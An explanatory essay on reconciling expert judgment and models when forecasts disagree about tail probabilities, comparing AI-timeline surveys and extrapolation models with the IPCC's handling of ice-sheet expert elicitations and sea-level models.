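# How to weigh expert judgment against models when forecasts of advanced AI disagree about the tails

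## What are judgment-based and model-based forecasts, and what does it mean to disagree about a tail?

Forecasts of advanced AI come from people who state probabilities and from explicit models that extrapolate trends in computing power, test scores or similar measures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's April–May 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that outperforms strong professionals at almost all desk work) around 2050 if it comes this century, with a 25% chance by 2039. Half a year later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used several trend extrapolations and a detailed model to give a 35–65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

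Part of that gap comes from differences in the question, assumptions and evidence rather than in method. The survey question was when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it arrives. Lifland and colleagues assumed that nobody deliberately slows development, and they had new evidence from autumn 2026 that the panel lacked. Still, a large disagreement about the chance of a very early arrival probably remains, and that chance matters most to anyone deciding how much precaution to take. Climate scientists met a similar problem when ice-sheet specialists thought extreme sea-level rise was far more likely than most ice-sheet models indicated.

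### Distributions, percentiles and tails

A forecast of this sort is a probability distribution, which spreads a total of 100% over the possible values of something unknown. For example, if X is the rise in sea level by 2100 in metres, the cumulative curve F(x) gives the probability that X is x or less. It starts near 0 for very low values and climbs to 1. The 83rd percentile is the value of x at which F reaches 0.83, so a forecaster whose 83rd percentile is one metre sees a 17% chance of a larger rise. The tails are the ranges at either end that hold little probability. They have no exact starting point, though people usually mean the outer 5 or 10% on one side.

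A date works almost the same way. Let T be the year in which AI reaches some milestone, so that F(t) is the probability that it has done so by year t. This curve need not climb to 1, because the milestone may never come. In the 2026 expert panel, the median expert gave 80% to AGI before 2100, and the dates quoted above apply only if it arrives by then. Multiplying the probabilities for those dates by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These results are approximate, since each figure is a median across different people. The median date is 2050 only if AGI arrives before 2100. With the 20% for "later or never" included, the curve crosses one half somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

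Suppose two forecasts of an AI milestone are both bell-shaped and centred on the start of 2040. Forecast A has a standard deviation of 6.1 years, and forecast B has a standard deviation of 3.9 years.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2030 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5th percentile | 2030.0 | 2033.6 |
| 25th percentile | 2035.9 | 2037.4 |
| Median | 2040.0 | 2040.0 |

The two forecasts have the same median, and their 25th percentiles are only a year and a half apart. But forecast A gives a 5% chance of arrival before 2030, ten times the 0.5% that B gives. Suppose an unprepared government would lose 1,000 units of whatever it cares about if arrival came before 2030, and that preparing uses 20 units and prevents the whole loss. The expected loss without preparation is 50 units under A and 5 under B, so preparing is worthwhile under A but not under B.

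Two forecasts disagree about a tail when they give materially different probabilities to outcomes beyond some threshold, whether or not their medians match. Both have to concern the same event under the same conditions and use roughly the same evidence, or the difference may be about something else. The size of the disagreement also depends on whether one compares dates or probabilities. A and B differ by 3.6 years at the 5th percentile, which sounds minor, but by a factor of ten in the probability they give to the event happening by 2030.

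### A date has an early tail and a late one

With sea level, people nearly always worry about the high end. With AI, the early end gets most of the attention because it leaves the least time to prepare, but there is also a long range of late dates, as well as the possibility that advanced AI never arrives. A fat tail (one with more probability in it than some comparison curve) at one end implies nothing about the other end.

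Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed ten forecasts, with figures dating from about 2022. One came from Metaculus, a website that aggregates its users' predictions, and another from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests. Metaculus gave a 10% chance by 2025, and Samotsvety gave the same chance by 2024. Their medians were also close, at 2039 and 2043, but their 90% points were 2193 and 2104, almost ninety years apart. Both 10% dates have since passed, so the figures are useful only for showing the shape of the forecasts. A single forecast can also be lopsided. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 2027.5, 2032.5 and 2085 for an "automated coder", an AI that can take over all the coding work at a leading AI company. His median is five years after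 his 10th percentile, but his 90th percentile is more than fifty years after his median.

Forecasters seldom state a whole probability curve. They give two or three points, and somebody else fills in the rest. Holden Karnofsky, for example, put the chance of "transformative AI" at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve, to the 2060 and 2100 figures and left out the one for 2036. The fitted curve reached 10% in 2024 and 24% by 2030. Karnofsky had never stated an early tail like that, and Epoch AI warned that the fit would miss important parts of what he believed. An assessor who compared that 24% with a model's output would mostly be comparing the model with Epoch AI's choice of curve.

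### The two kinds of forecast, and the blurred line between them

To make a model-based forecast, a forecaster writes down how a set of inputs determines a date, estimates the inputs, and computes a distribution over dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report is a well-known example. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as a human brain, using comparisons ranging from the computation a brain does in one lifetime to all the computation evolution needed to produce it. Cotra then projected how much computation a developer could afford in each future year, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. The forecast date is the year in which the affordable amount overtakes the required amount, and uncertainty about the inputs makes the forecast a distribution over years.

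A judgment-based forecast is one or more probabilities that a person or group states without such a procedure. Examples include expert surveys and the aggregated predictions on Metaculus. Epoch AI split its ten forecasts into model-based and judgment-based ones, and roughly matched these to "prior-forming" and "posterior-forming" predictions. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability before taking in some piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. On this reading, a model supplies a disciplined starting point from one line of evidence, which a person then weighs together with everything else they know.

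The gloss is useful but only partly true, because models also rely on plenty of judgment. In the biological anchors report, estimates of the required computation range from 10^24 to 10^52 operations, and the modeller decides how much weight to give each comparison. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the parameter values in its own model and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

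Such guesses can determine the shape of the tail. The AI Futures Model started from the "time horizon", a measure by the evaluation group METR of the longest tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete about half the time. One parameter controls whether each further doubling of that horizon gets easier. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), that parameter alone could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut another input from 3 years to 1 year because a newly released AI system seemed impressive. That change may well have been right, but it was a judgment of the sort a survey respondent makes.

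*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, illustrates the effect with a three-parameter version. It uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling of (uplift − 1) every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 doublings, which at 5 months each is 21 months and gives a date of spring 2028. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, after a correction for one unusually strong model, implied a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would move the date up to late 2027. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to two colleagues who felt the trend was slower, so their judgment accounts for some of the roughly half-year difference in this "model-based" date.

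Judgment-based forecasts can also depend on models, since forecasters have often read the models and some start from an extrapolation and then adjust it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described doing this in January 2026. The existing trend implied that the best AI systems would have a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress might have been faster than the trend, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40. Epoch AI's review counts Cotra's biological anchors report (median 2052) as a model and Cotra's update two years later (median 2040) as a judgment, although Cotra derived the update from the same model.

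Model builders also adjust their models' output. The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of the automated coder by January 2030, but Brendan Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Forecasters often call the result an "all things considered" view. A plainer name is an adjusted forecast.

The most workable test is whether a stranger could rerun the forecast. If someone can change an input and get a new curve without consulting the forecaster, the forecast is model-based, even if many of the inputs are guesses. Otherwise it is judgment-based, however much modelling the forecaster had in mind. By this test, Halstead's 70% is model-based and the 60% is judgment-based. The distinction matters when combining the two kinds of forecast, because averaging a survey with a model counts the model twice if the respondents have already taken it into account.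 However, the AI Futures Project thought that most experts had not considered AGI forecasting much at all, and a respondent who has never looked at a model has no "posterior" with respect to it.

### Calibration and ambiguity

Calibration, one measure of how far to trust a curve, is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 5%, about one in twenty should occur. Calibration is easy to check for weather forecasts but very hard to check for tails. Suppose that one forecaster gives 5% to each of twenty unrelated events, another gives 0.5%, and none of the events happens. The chance of that result was 36% if the first forecaster was right and 90% if the second was, so the record does little to show which forecaster is better calibrated. The arrival of advanced AI is a single event, which gives even less evidence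 than twenty.

Small surprises along the way carry some information. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues concluded from a METR estimate that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability under 4% to a speed-up that large by that month. If the METR estimate is right, something they had placed in a tail has happened. A single miss is compatible with good calibration, but it is a reason to doubt that the tail was so thin, and they went looking for errors in the model.

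Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probability distribution is right, as opposed to the uncertainty within any one of them. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, trace the term to the economist Daniel Ellsberg and say that ambiguity arises when several reasonable distributions exist and analysts cannot confidently weight them. Their example is global sea level in 2100, for which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had four competing distributions, one based on expert judgment about the ice sheets. The spread within each distribution shows the ordinary uncertainty, and the differences between the distributions show the ambiguity.

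A similar but rougher split is possible for a group of experts. The spread of their combined forecast is the average spread within each person's forecast, which reflects individual uncertainty, plus the spread between people's forecasts, which reflects disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier report on the expert panel that also produced the 2050 figure, the two parts were about equal.

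### The assessor's question

An assessor is whoever has to turn such forecasts into advice, perhaps a government office or a scientific panel. When a survey and a model give different tails, the assessor must decide what to report and how much weight to give each. One option is to merge the forecasts into a single curve using an averaging rule. Another is to publish the curves side by side so that readers can see the disagreement. A third is to set the weights by the forecasters' past accuracy, which requires a track record.

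Epoch AI averaged model-based and judgment-based forecasts separately. The average chance of transformative AI by 2030 was 8% for the models and 25% for the judgments, a threefold difference in the early tail. Epoch AI set the weights by asking its own staff how much they trusted each forecast. For the biological anchors model, three of the answers were 0.76, 0.42 and 0.83.

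## What happened when ice-sheet experts and ice-sheet models disagreed?

Ice-sheet specialists and ice-sheet models have produced different upper tails for sea-level rise for more than a decade. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, has had to address the subject every few years and has changed its treatment almost every time.

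### Why the ice sheets dominate the upper tail

The Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets lost enough ice between 1992 and 2020 to raise the sea by about 2 cm, according to *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* (Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. Warming water and melting mountain glaciers account for most of the 20 cm rise since 1901. But all the world's mountain glaciers could add less than half a metre, and water expands fairly predictably as it warms, so a rise of two metres by 2100 would have to come mostly from the ice sheets.

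Glaciologists worry about two mechanisms in particular. Much of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on rock that lies below sea level, by as much as 2,500 m in places, and slopes downwards towards the interior. Where the ice meets the ocean, it lifts off the bed at the "grounding line" and floats as an ice shelf. Shelves press against the sides of their bays and slow the ice behind them, an effect called buttressing. When warm seawater thins a shelf, the ice behind it speeds up, and the grounding line can retreat into deeper water. The ice there is thicker and drains faster, which causes further retreat. Part of West Antarctica may already be undergoing this process, called the marine ice-sheet instability. The marine ice-cliff instability is more speculative. If a shelf breaks up quickly, it may leave behind a cliff so tall that the ice cannot bear its own weight. The cliff collapses and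 exposes another, which may be just as tall. Nobody has directly observed a runaway collapse of this kind.

*Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) explains why models have trouble with both mechanisms. Detailed satellite records cover only a few decades. Conditions at the base of the ice, which affect how fast it moves, are inaccessible and will probably remain so. In the 1990s satellites detected rapid changes in West Antarctica and Greenland that the models of the time did not reproduce. Few newer models reproduce recent observations either, and their estimates for Antarctica differ even on whether the ice sheet is raising or lowering sea level. Each instability also has a threshold, so a model can contain the right physics and still put the threshold in the wrong place. Modellers often leave out a process they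 cannot represent, and the resulting distribution gives no probability to outcomes that only that process could cause.

Experts can draw on evidence that is hard to build into a model. About 14,500 years ago, the sea rose 8–15 m over several centuries, at 2–4 cm a year. In the last warm period between ice ages, roughly 125,000 years ago, it stood 5–10 m higher than now, although the world was only 0.5–1.5 °C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. Bamber and colleagues took such records as evidence that ice sheets can add around four metres a century. The records are a weaker guide to the next eighty years, because much of the first rise came from a North American ice sheet that no longer exists. Fox-Kemper and colleagues had low confidence in using past sea levels to quantify near-term rise.

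### From "unlikely" to "several tenths of a meter"

In 1978, before the IPCC existed, the glaciologist John Mercer warned of a "threat of disaster" in West Antarctica. He added that nobody could tell whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Kopp and colleagues, several of whom helped write the IPCC's later sea-level chapters, reviewed how the panel responded to his warning.

The IPCC left rapid ice loss out of the projection tables in its first three reports. It called a rapid break-up of West Antarctica "unlikely" within a century in 1990, gave it a "low" likelihood in 1995, and in 2001 judged major loss of grounded ice "very unlikely" before 2100. Yet the 1995 report also conceded that scientists knew too little about when a surge might happen to quantify the risk, which is hard to reconcile with a confident "low". Kopp and colleagues argue that the panel treated an ambiguous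 risk as an improbable one. Anyone who used the tables therefore got a distribution whose upper tail left out rapid ice loss.

The ice-sheet models then failed to explain a series of observations. In the Fourth Assessment Report (2007), the panel said it could not assess how likely faster ice discharge was, and it gave neither a best estimate nor a likely range for total sea-level rise. It reported the 5th to 95th percentile range of the model results as the spread of the models, without attaching a probability. It estimated that faster discharge might add up to 17 cm by the 2090s under the highest emissions, but left this out of the totals.

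Some observers called the refusal courageous. Others objected that a range covering only some ice processes would confuse people, and this objection has held up rather well. Kopp and colleagues thought that some users had probably planned on the partial range alone, since the warning was missing from the figures and tables that users copy. A few national assessments did better. The United Kingdom's 2009 assessment used the discharge estimate as a comparison for a separate high-end scenario.

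In the Fifth Assessment Report (2013) the panel went back to giving a likely range, with an adjustment. It took the 5th to 95th percentile range of its model results, which would contain the truth nine times in ten if the models were taken at face value, and called it only "likely", meaning about a two-thirds chance. For a bell-shaped distribution this is the same as multiplying the standard deviation by about 1.7. The adjustment was informal expert judgment, so the panel's "model-based" range did not come from models alone. The size of the adjustment had little to do with ice. Several lines of evidence on how strongly the climate warms suggested that the models' 5th to 95th percentile range for warming deserved only a "likely", and the panel applied the same adjustment to everything it derived from those models, including sea level.

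The panel added that only the collapse of Antarctic ice resting below sea level could push sea-level rise substantially above the likely range this century. It had medium confidence that the additional rise would not exceed "several tenths of a meter", but it gave no probability that such a collapse would begin. Few of the regional assessments that relied on the report included this caveat.

### The elicitations of 2012 and 2018

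Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall had meanwhile asked ice-sheet specialists for their own estimates, in an elicitation they ran in 2012 and published in 2013. For a warming of about 3.5 °C, the combined experts gave a median ice-sheet contribution to sea-level rise of 29 cm between 2010 and 2100, with a 5th percentile of 10 cm and a 95th percentile of 84 cm. They expected about two thirds of the contribution to come from Greenland. The size of the upper tail depends partly on how the experts' answers are pooled, and other researchers later disputed how to pool them.

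Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues repeated the exercise in early 2018 with a more elaborate design, reported in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They invited 31 active researchers, and 22 took part, 13 at a two-day workshop in Washington and 9 at an identical one near London. The experts discussed the questions as a group and then answered alone, over six to eight hours. On the second day they saw the preliminary combined results and could revise their answers, though few did.

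An ice sheet raises the sea through surface runoff (meltwater) and discharge (ice flowing into the ocean), and lowers it through accumulation (snowfall). Each expert estimated the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each process on the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They gave separate estimates for two temperature paths, one levelling off in 2100 at 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and the other at 5 °C. The organisers specified temperatures instead of emissions so that experts' opinions about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet would not affect their answers about ice.

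The organisers discarded two experts' answers because one had used different definitions of the processes and the other had misread the baseline. They weighted the remaining experts by their performance on sixteen test questions, which gave all the weight to eight of them. The table compares the result with the Fifth Report's range for very high emissions, a scenario with nearly the same warming as the 5 °C path. All figures are centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100.

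| | 5th percentile | 17th | Median | 83rd | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC Fifth Report, very high emissions | not given | 6 | 19 | 35 | not given |
| 2018 experts, 2 °C path | 3 | 12 | 26 | 53 | 81 |
| 2018 experts, 5 °C path | 7 | 22 | 51 | 112 | 178 |

At the 83rd percentile, the experts' estimate was 112 cm and the panel's was 35 cm. The experts' 178 cm is a 95th percentile, so it can't be compared directly with the panel's figure. After adjusting the experts' answers to the Fifth Report's slightly cooler path, Bamber and colleagues still found an upper end almost three times as high as the panel's. The experts also thought it more likely than not that the ice sheets would exceed 35 cm, the upper end of the panel's likely range. The panel had added a sentence allowing for "several tenths of a meter" more. If that means 50 cm, its worst case becomes 85 cm, and the experts saw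 a greater than 17% chance of passing that.

Total sea-level rise on the 5 °C path, which adds ocean expansion, glaciers and changes in water stored on land to the ice sheets' contribution, had a median of 1.11 m and a 95th percentile of 2.38 m. Bamber and colleagues concluded that coastal planners should consider scenarios above two metres. The spread was much wider for 2200, when the experts' 5th percentile for the ice sheets alone on the same path was 5 cm and their 95th was 7.5 m. At the low end, extra snowfall over Antarctica might offset nearly all the ice loss.

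#### How the experts' pieces add up

The tail of the total depends on whether bad outcomes among its nine uncertain contributions tend to occur together. On the 5 °C path in 2300, the 95th percentiles for the three ice sheets are 498, 332 and 378 cm, excluding the rate at which the sheets were already losing ice. These add up to 1,208 cm, but that would be the 95th percentile of the total only if all three sheets always reached their extremes together. If the sheets were independent, the 95th percentile would be 823 cm. With the links that the experts described, it was 966 cm.

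To find those links, the organisers asked the experts an unfamiliar question. If discharge from Greenland turns out above your 95th percentile, what is the probability that runoff from Greenland is above your 95th percentile too? If the two were unrelated, the answer would be 5%. Someone who thinks that only extreme warming could produce the first outcome may answer 50% or 80%. Statisticians call this link between extremes tail dependence. The usual bell-curve model of correlation cannot represent it, because in that model even a strong link fades away at the extremes. Including the experts' links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

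The effect was larger in the far tail. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reworked the 2018 answers for 2100 on the 5 °C path with a more flexible model of how the ice-sheet processes depend on one another. Allowing for dependence, rather than treating the processes as independent, left the mean at 59 cm, lowered the median from 48 to 44 cm and raised the 95th percentile from 1.48 to 1.65 m. The chance of more than two metres from the ice sheets alone went from 1% to 4.8%. This nearly fivefold increase did not require any expert to change their view of any single process. A modeller who combines separate ice-sheet results as though they were independent would likewise understate the chance of extreme sea-level rise.

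Kurowicka and colleagues also showed that the eight weighted experts disagreed widely. One put the 95th percentile just below a metre and another at 2.1 m. The two experts with the most weight, who together held more than half of it, had mean estimates of 79 cm and 43 cm respectively. "The experts' tail" therefore combines quite different opinions, some of them not far from the higher model results.

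#### What moved the experts between 2012 and 2018

The 2012 and 2018 results are not exactly comparable because the temperatures and the questions differed. The closest comparison excludes the rate of ice loss that was already under way. On that basis, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles in 2018 were −5, 18 and 73 cm for the 2 °C path and −1, 43 and 170 cm for the 5 °C path. Halfway between the two paths, at 3.5 °C, the median would be near 30 cm and the 95th percentile near 120 cm, compared with 29 and 84 cm in 2012. This crude interpolation suggests that the experts' median barely changed in six years while their 95th percentile rose by almost half.

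Bamber and colleagues called this "negative learning", meaning that research can reveal new ways for a system to behave and so widen the justified range of forecasts. They thought the likely causes were new work on Antarctica's sensitivity in past warm periods, the first continent-wide simulations of the ice-cliff mechanism in 2016, and growing evidence that Greenland's losses were part of a lasting trend. Of the 22 experts, 18 attributed the recent speed-up in Greenland's losses largely or entirely to outside forcing such as global warming, a clear shift since 2012. They remained as divided as before on West Antarctica, with seven favouring natural variability, seven favouring outside forcing and eight giving the two equal weight. Modellers who calibrate on recent West Antarctic trends also have to take a position on that question, and the experts did not agree on one.

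Many of the people who knew best what the models contained took part in the exercise, so it is hard to see the dispute as one between modellers and everybody else. They included Rob DeConto, the lead scientist on the simulations of ice cliffs; Sophie Nowicki and Hélène Seroussi, who led work on the largest comparison of ice-sheet models; and Anders Levermann, who led another. Outsiders cannot tell who gave which answers, so these modellers may have been among the more cautious participants. Still, the group's pooled answer was that the models were missing a good deal.

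According to a commentary in Resources on the 2018 study, the earlier estimate had a thinner tail because of the IPCC's procedure. People who have to agree on a text tend to concentrate on the likely outcomes, because consensus about the unlikely ones is harder to reach. That explanation is plausible, and it fits the panel's decision to give only likely ranges in 2013. But the elicitation has a weakness too, because experts who answer together can be influenced by the same research. In 2018 the ice-cliff simulations were two years old and widely discussed, and the group that produced them has since lowered its results considerably.

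### The Sixth Report's four projections

In its 2019 special report on the oceans, the IPCC plotted the elicitation's results for 2300 as separate bars beside its main projections. For the Sixth Assessment Report, it produced four complete sea-level projections, which shared most of their components and differed mainly in how they treated the ice sheets. *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* (Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues, 2024) summarizes them.

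The first set of projections used the Ice Sheet Model Intercomparison Project, in which many groups ran their own ice-sheet models under common climate conditions. A statistical emulator, a fast approximation of the models, then estimated results for combinations of inputs that nobody had run. The organisers did not require models to reproduce the historical record. Each group subtracted a control run with a constant climate to remove artificial drift, but this also removed any real, continuing response to past warming. The IPCC's chapter team used observations to add that response back, as 1.7 cm of sea-level rise from Greenland and 2.8 cm from Antarctica by 2100.

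The second projection took its Antarctic component from another group of models, the Linear Antarctic Response Model Intercomparison Project. Each modelling team imposed an extra 8 m a year of melting under the ice shelves and recorded how the ice sheet responded over a century. The organisers treated that response as linear and applied it to 20,000 random combinations of warming, ocean response and sensitivity of the ice to melting. This method covers the ocean's influence thoroughly but excludes any process that amplifies itself, including the marine ice-sheet instability, which is by definition not linear.

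The third took its Antarctic component from DeConto's model, the only one that simulated collapsing ice cliffs, and the fourth took its components for both ice sheets from the 2018 elicitation.

The chapter team assigned medium confidence to the first two and low confidence to the other two. In IPCC usage, confidence describes the amount and agreement of the evidence, and likelihood is a separate scale. The elicitation received low confidence because there was little evidence and little agreement among scientists about ice cliffs, and perhaps about other processes that the experts had in mind. The Fifth Report had widened the model range by judgment. The team instead reported the model ensembles as they stood and used the other two projections to show the uncertainty about what the ensembles left out.

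The team used a probability box, or p-box, to present several distributions at once. If four projections each give a value for the 83rd percentile of sea-level rise, the p-box at that percentile runs from the lowest of the four values to the highest. Doing this at every percentile produces a band that contains all four cumulative curves, and the band's width measures the ambiguity. Under every projection, there is at least a 66% chance of an outcome between the lowest 17th percentile and the highest 83rd percentile. The team built its likely range this way from the two medium-confidence projections. For very high emissions, the range was 0.63–1.01 m by 2100, with a median of 0.77 m.

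The p-box for all four projections is far wider. Grandey and colleagues calculated that the chance of more than a metre of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions runs from 2% to 51% across the four. Under low emissions it runs from 0% to 7%, so the ambiguity depends heavily on how much the ice warms. A figure near one half is about what the elicitation would imply, since Bamber and colleagues' own total had a median of 1.11 m. The p-box does not rank the projections, so it cannot give a single probability of exceeding a metre. The chapter team declined to state a 5th to 95th percentile range, and Grandey and colleagues later merged the four projections into one curve to supply it.

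The models also disagreed with each other. The top of the likely range, 1.01 m, is the higher of the two ensembles' 83rd percentiles, so one ensemble must have given about a 17% chance of exceeding a metre. The lowest of the four figures was 2%, which can hardly have come from the elicitation, because its median was higher than the main model ensemble's and its spread much wider. Two model-based projections of the same probability therefore differed by a factor of about eight. The models differed even more for 2300. Under very high emissions, the ice-cliff model gave a total rise of 9.5–16.2 m, while the more conventional methods and the expert elicitation gave 1.7–6.3 m.

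The team put the low-confidence results in the main tables and drew one of them as a dashed curve in the report's summary for policymakers, so that readers would see them. The label in the curve's caption, "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", is unfortunate. The report's glossary uses the phrase for outcomes whose probability is either low or not well known, and here the second meaning applies. The dashed curve follows the upper 83rd percentile of the low-confidence p-box, which means that at least one of the four projections gave about a 17% chance of something worse, and few people would call that a low likelihood.

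Some official estimates also came down because of the Sixth Report. A United States government task force lowered its highest scenario for 2100 from 2.5 m to 2.0 m.

### The ice-cliff dispute since 2016

The ice-cliff mechanism accounts for most of the gap between projections for 2300. DeConto and David Pollard's original simulations, in 2016, assumed that cliffs start to fail once they stand 80 m above the water and can then retreat at up to 10 m a day. Those numbers came from limited observations of two glaciers, one in Greenland and one on the Antarctic Peninsula. Under very high emissions, the simulations projected that Antarctica would add up to a metre to sea level by 2100 and more than 15 m by 2300. In 2021 the same group revised those figures to about 0.35 m and 9 m.

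Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable*, tested the mechanism with three ice-sheet models that use different numerical methods. They replaced the old cliff rule with one from a detailed simulation of how ice deforms and breaks. Under the new rule, cliffs stand until they reach 135 m, and just above that height they retreat at about 1 m a day. The rate rises steeply for taller cliffs and has no upper limit, so it was not obvious in advance that the new rule would produce less retreat.

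They concentrated on Thwaites Glacier, where the runaway had started in previous simulations. In the first experiment, they removed its entire floating shelf at once, in 2015, and ran the models for a hundred years. The front stayed near its starting position in all three. Only a few stretches of the cliff were above the 135 m threshold, and losing the shelf made the glacier flow up to 3 km a year faster and thin by 100–150 m a year near the front, which lowered the cliff. In the second experiment, they first forced the grounding line back by 1 km a year for fifty years, into the deep basin where earlier work had predicted cliffs of more than 200 m, and then removed the shelf. Large parts of the front now exceeded the threshold, but it stopped after retreating slightly for a couple of years. In further tests, the cliffs had to collapse 25 times faster before the retreat ran away.

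Morlighem and colleagues picked pessimistic settings nearly everywhere. They removed the shelf instantly, used the fastest collapse rates in the new rule, and let no debris pile up to support the cliff. But the team that devised the rule considered it conservative, because its model handles slow deformation and sudden fracture one after the other, while in real ice they interact and probably bring cliffs down sooner and at lower heights. The simulations also leave out ordinary calving of large flat icebergs. A factor of 25 is a wide margin, but it is measured against a rule that probably understates the danger. The second experiment ran only to 2085, so it provides little evidence about the 2300 figures, where the ice-cliff model differs most from everything else.

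The result also does not mean that West Antarctica is safe. Marine ice-sheet instability can occur without tall cliffs, and Morlighem and colleagues explicitly left open that possibility. They said in an account for Scientific American that their findings called the IPCC's worst case into question but did not mean that Thwaites was stable.

If ice cliffs turned out not to matter this century, probably only part of the experts' upper tail would have to be removed. In their 2022 paper, Bamber and colleagues re-examined the 2018 answers to see which processes produced the uncertainty. For 2100 on the 5 °C path, discharge from West Antarctica had a median of 15 cm and a 95th percentile of 91 cm. The experts ranked the loss of buttressing as its main driver and expected ice cliffs to become more important after 2100. The two are hard to separate, though, because an ice shelf has to be lost before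 a cliff can appear. Antarctica contributes 134 cm of the 194 cm average in the top tenth of the experts' distribution for 2100, whereas Greenland supplies about half of the average across the whole distribution. An expert who had relied on the 2016 simulations would presumably answer lower today, which would shrink the far tail.

Ice cliffs have little to do with Greenland's contribution to sea-level rise. Estimated runoff there had a median of 11 cm and a 95th percentile of 74 cm, an uncertainty nearly as large as that for West Antarctica's discharge. This surprised Bamber and colleagues, since scientists understand surface melting fairly well. But models given identical climate data for 1980–2012 still differed threefold in runoff, partly because they treat the reflectivity of the surface differently, which falls as dust and algae darken the ice. The models in the big intercomparison projected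 that Greenland would add 9 cm by 2100 under very high emissions, give or take 5 cm. In the 2010s, before most of the projected warming, the ice sheet was already losing enough ice to raise sea level by 8 cm a century, so Bamber and colleagues inferred that the models respond too weakly.

The Sixth Report's likely range for Greenland under very high emissions is 9–18 cm, while the experts' range on the 5 °C path is 10–60 cm. A separate model, which resolves individual glaciers and samples its uncertain inputs widely, gave 14–33 cm for nearly the same percentiles. This is closer to the experts' range, but the top of their range is still almost twice as high.

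## How far apart are AI surveys and AI extrapolation models?

In nearly every comparison of sea-level forecasts, experts gave the dangerous extreme a higher probability than models did. AI forecasts show no consistent pattern. In 2022, people forecasting by judgment gave early arrival of advanced AI a much higher chance than the models did, but by 2026 a large expert panel gave it a much lower chance than the best-known extrapolations did. This is partly because forecasters had begun to build a different sort of model, which is easier to explain after showing how a model gets from computing power to a date.

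### From computing power to a date

A compute-based model compares the number of arithmetic operations needed to train an AI that reaches the milestone with the trend in "effective compute", the training computation available to the best-funded developer in a given year. Nobody knows how many operations are needed, so the modeller puts a probability distribution on the number, usually over powers of ten because the plausible values are so far apart. Effective compute is the money spent on a training run multiplied by the operations each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as many operations for the same result doubles effective compute.

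Write R for the requirement and E(t) for effective compute in year t. The milestone arrives in the first year T when E(t) is at least as large as R, so

P(T ≤ t) = P(R ≤ E(t)).

The chance that advanced AI arrives by a given year is the share of the distribution of compute requirements that lies below the effective compute available by then. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates of spending, hardware and algorithms add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

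In an invented example, a developer can afford 10^25 effective operations today. Hardware halves in price every two years and algorithms double in efficiency every two years. Together they quadruple effective compute every two years, which adds 0.3 powers of ten a year. Rising spending adds another 0.4 powers of ten a year for ten years, after which no company can afford to raise it further. The compute required for advanced AI is equally likely to lie anywhere from 10^25 to 10^45 operations, so each of the twenty powers of ten holds 5% of the probability.

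For the first ten years, effective compute grows by 0.7 powers of ten a year, and each year adds 3.5 percentage points to the chance that advanced AI has arrived. After that, spending stops growing, so effective compute grows by 0.3 powers of ten a year and each year adds 1.5 points. The table gives the number of years until the chance of arrival reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and how those numbers change when one input changes.

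| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 3 | 20 | 47 |
| Spending grows for five years, not ten | 3 | 27 | 53 |
| Twice the probability on the lowest two powers of ten | 1 | 16 | 46 |
| 20% chance that no amount of computation is enough | 4 | 28 | never |

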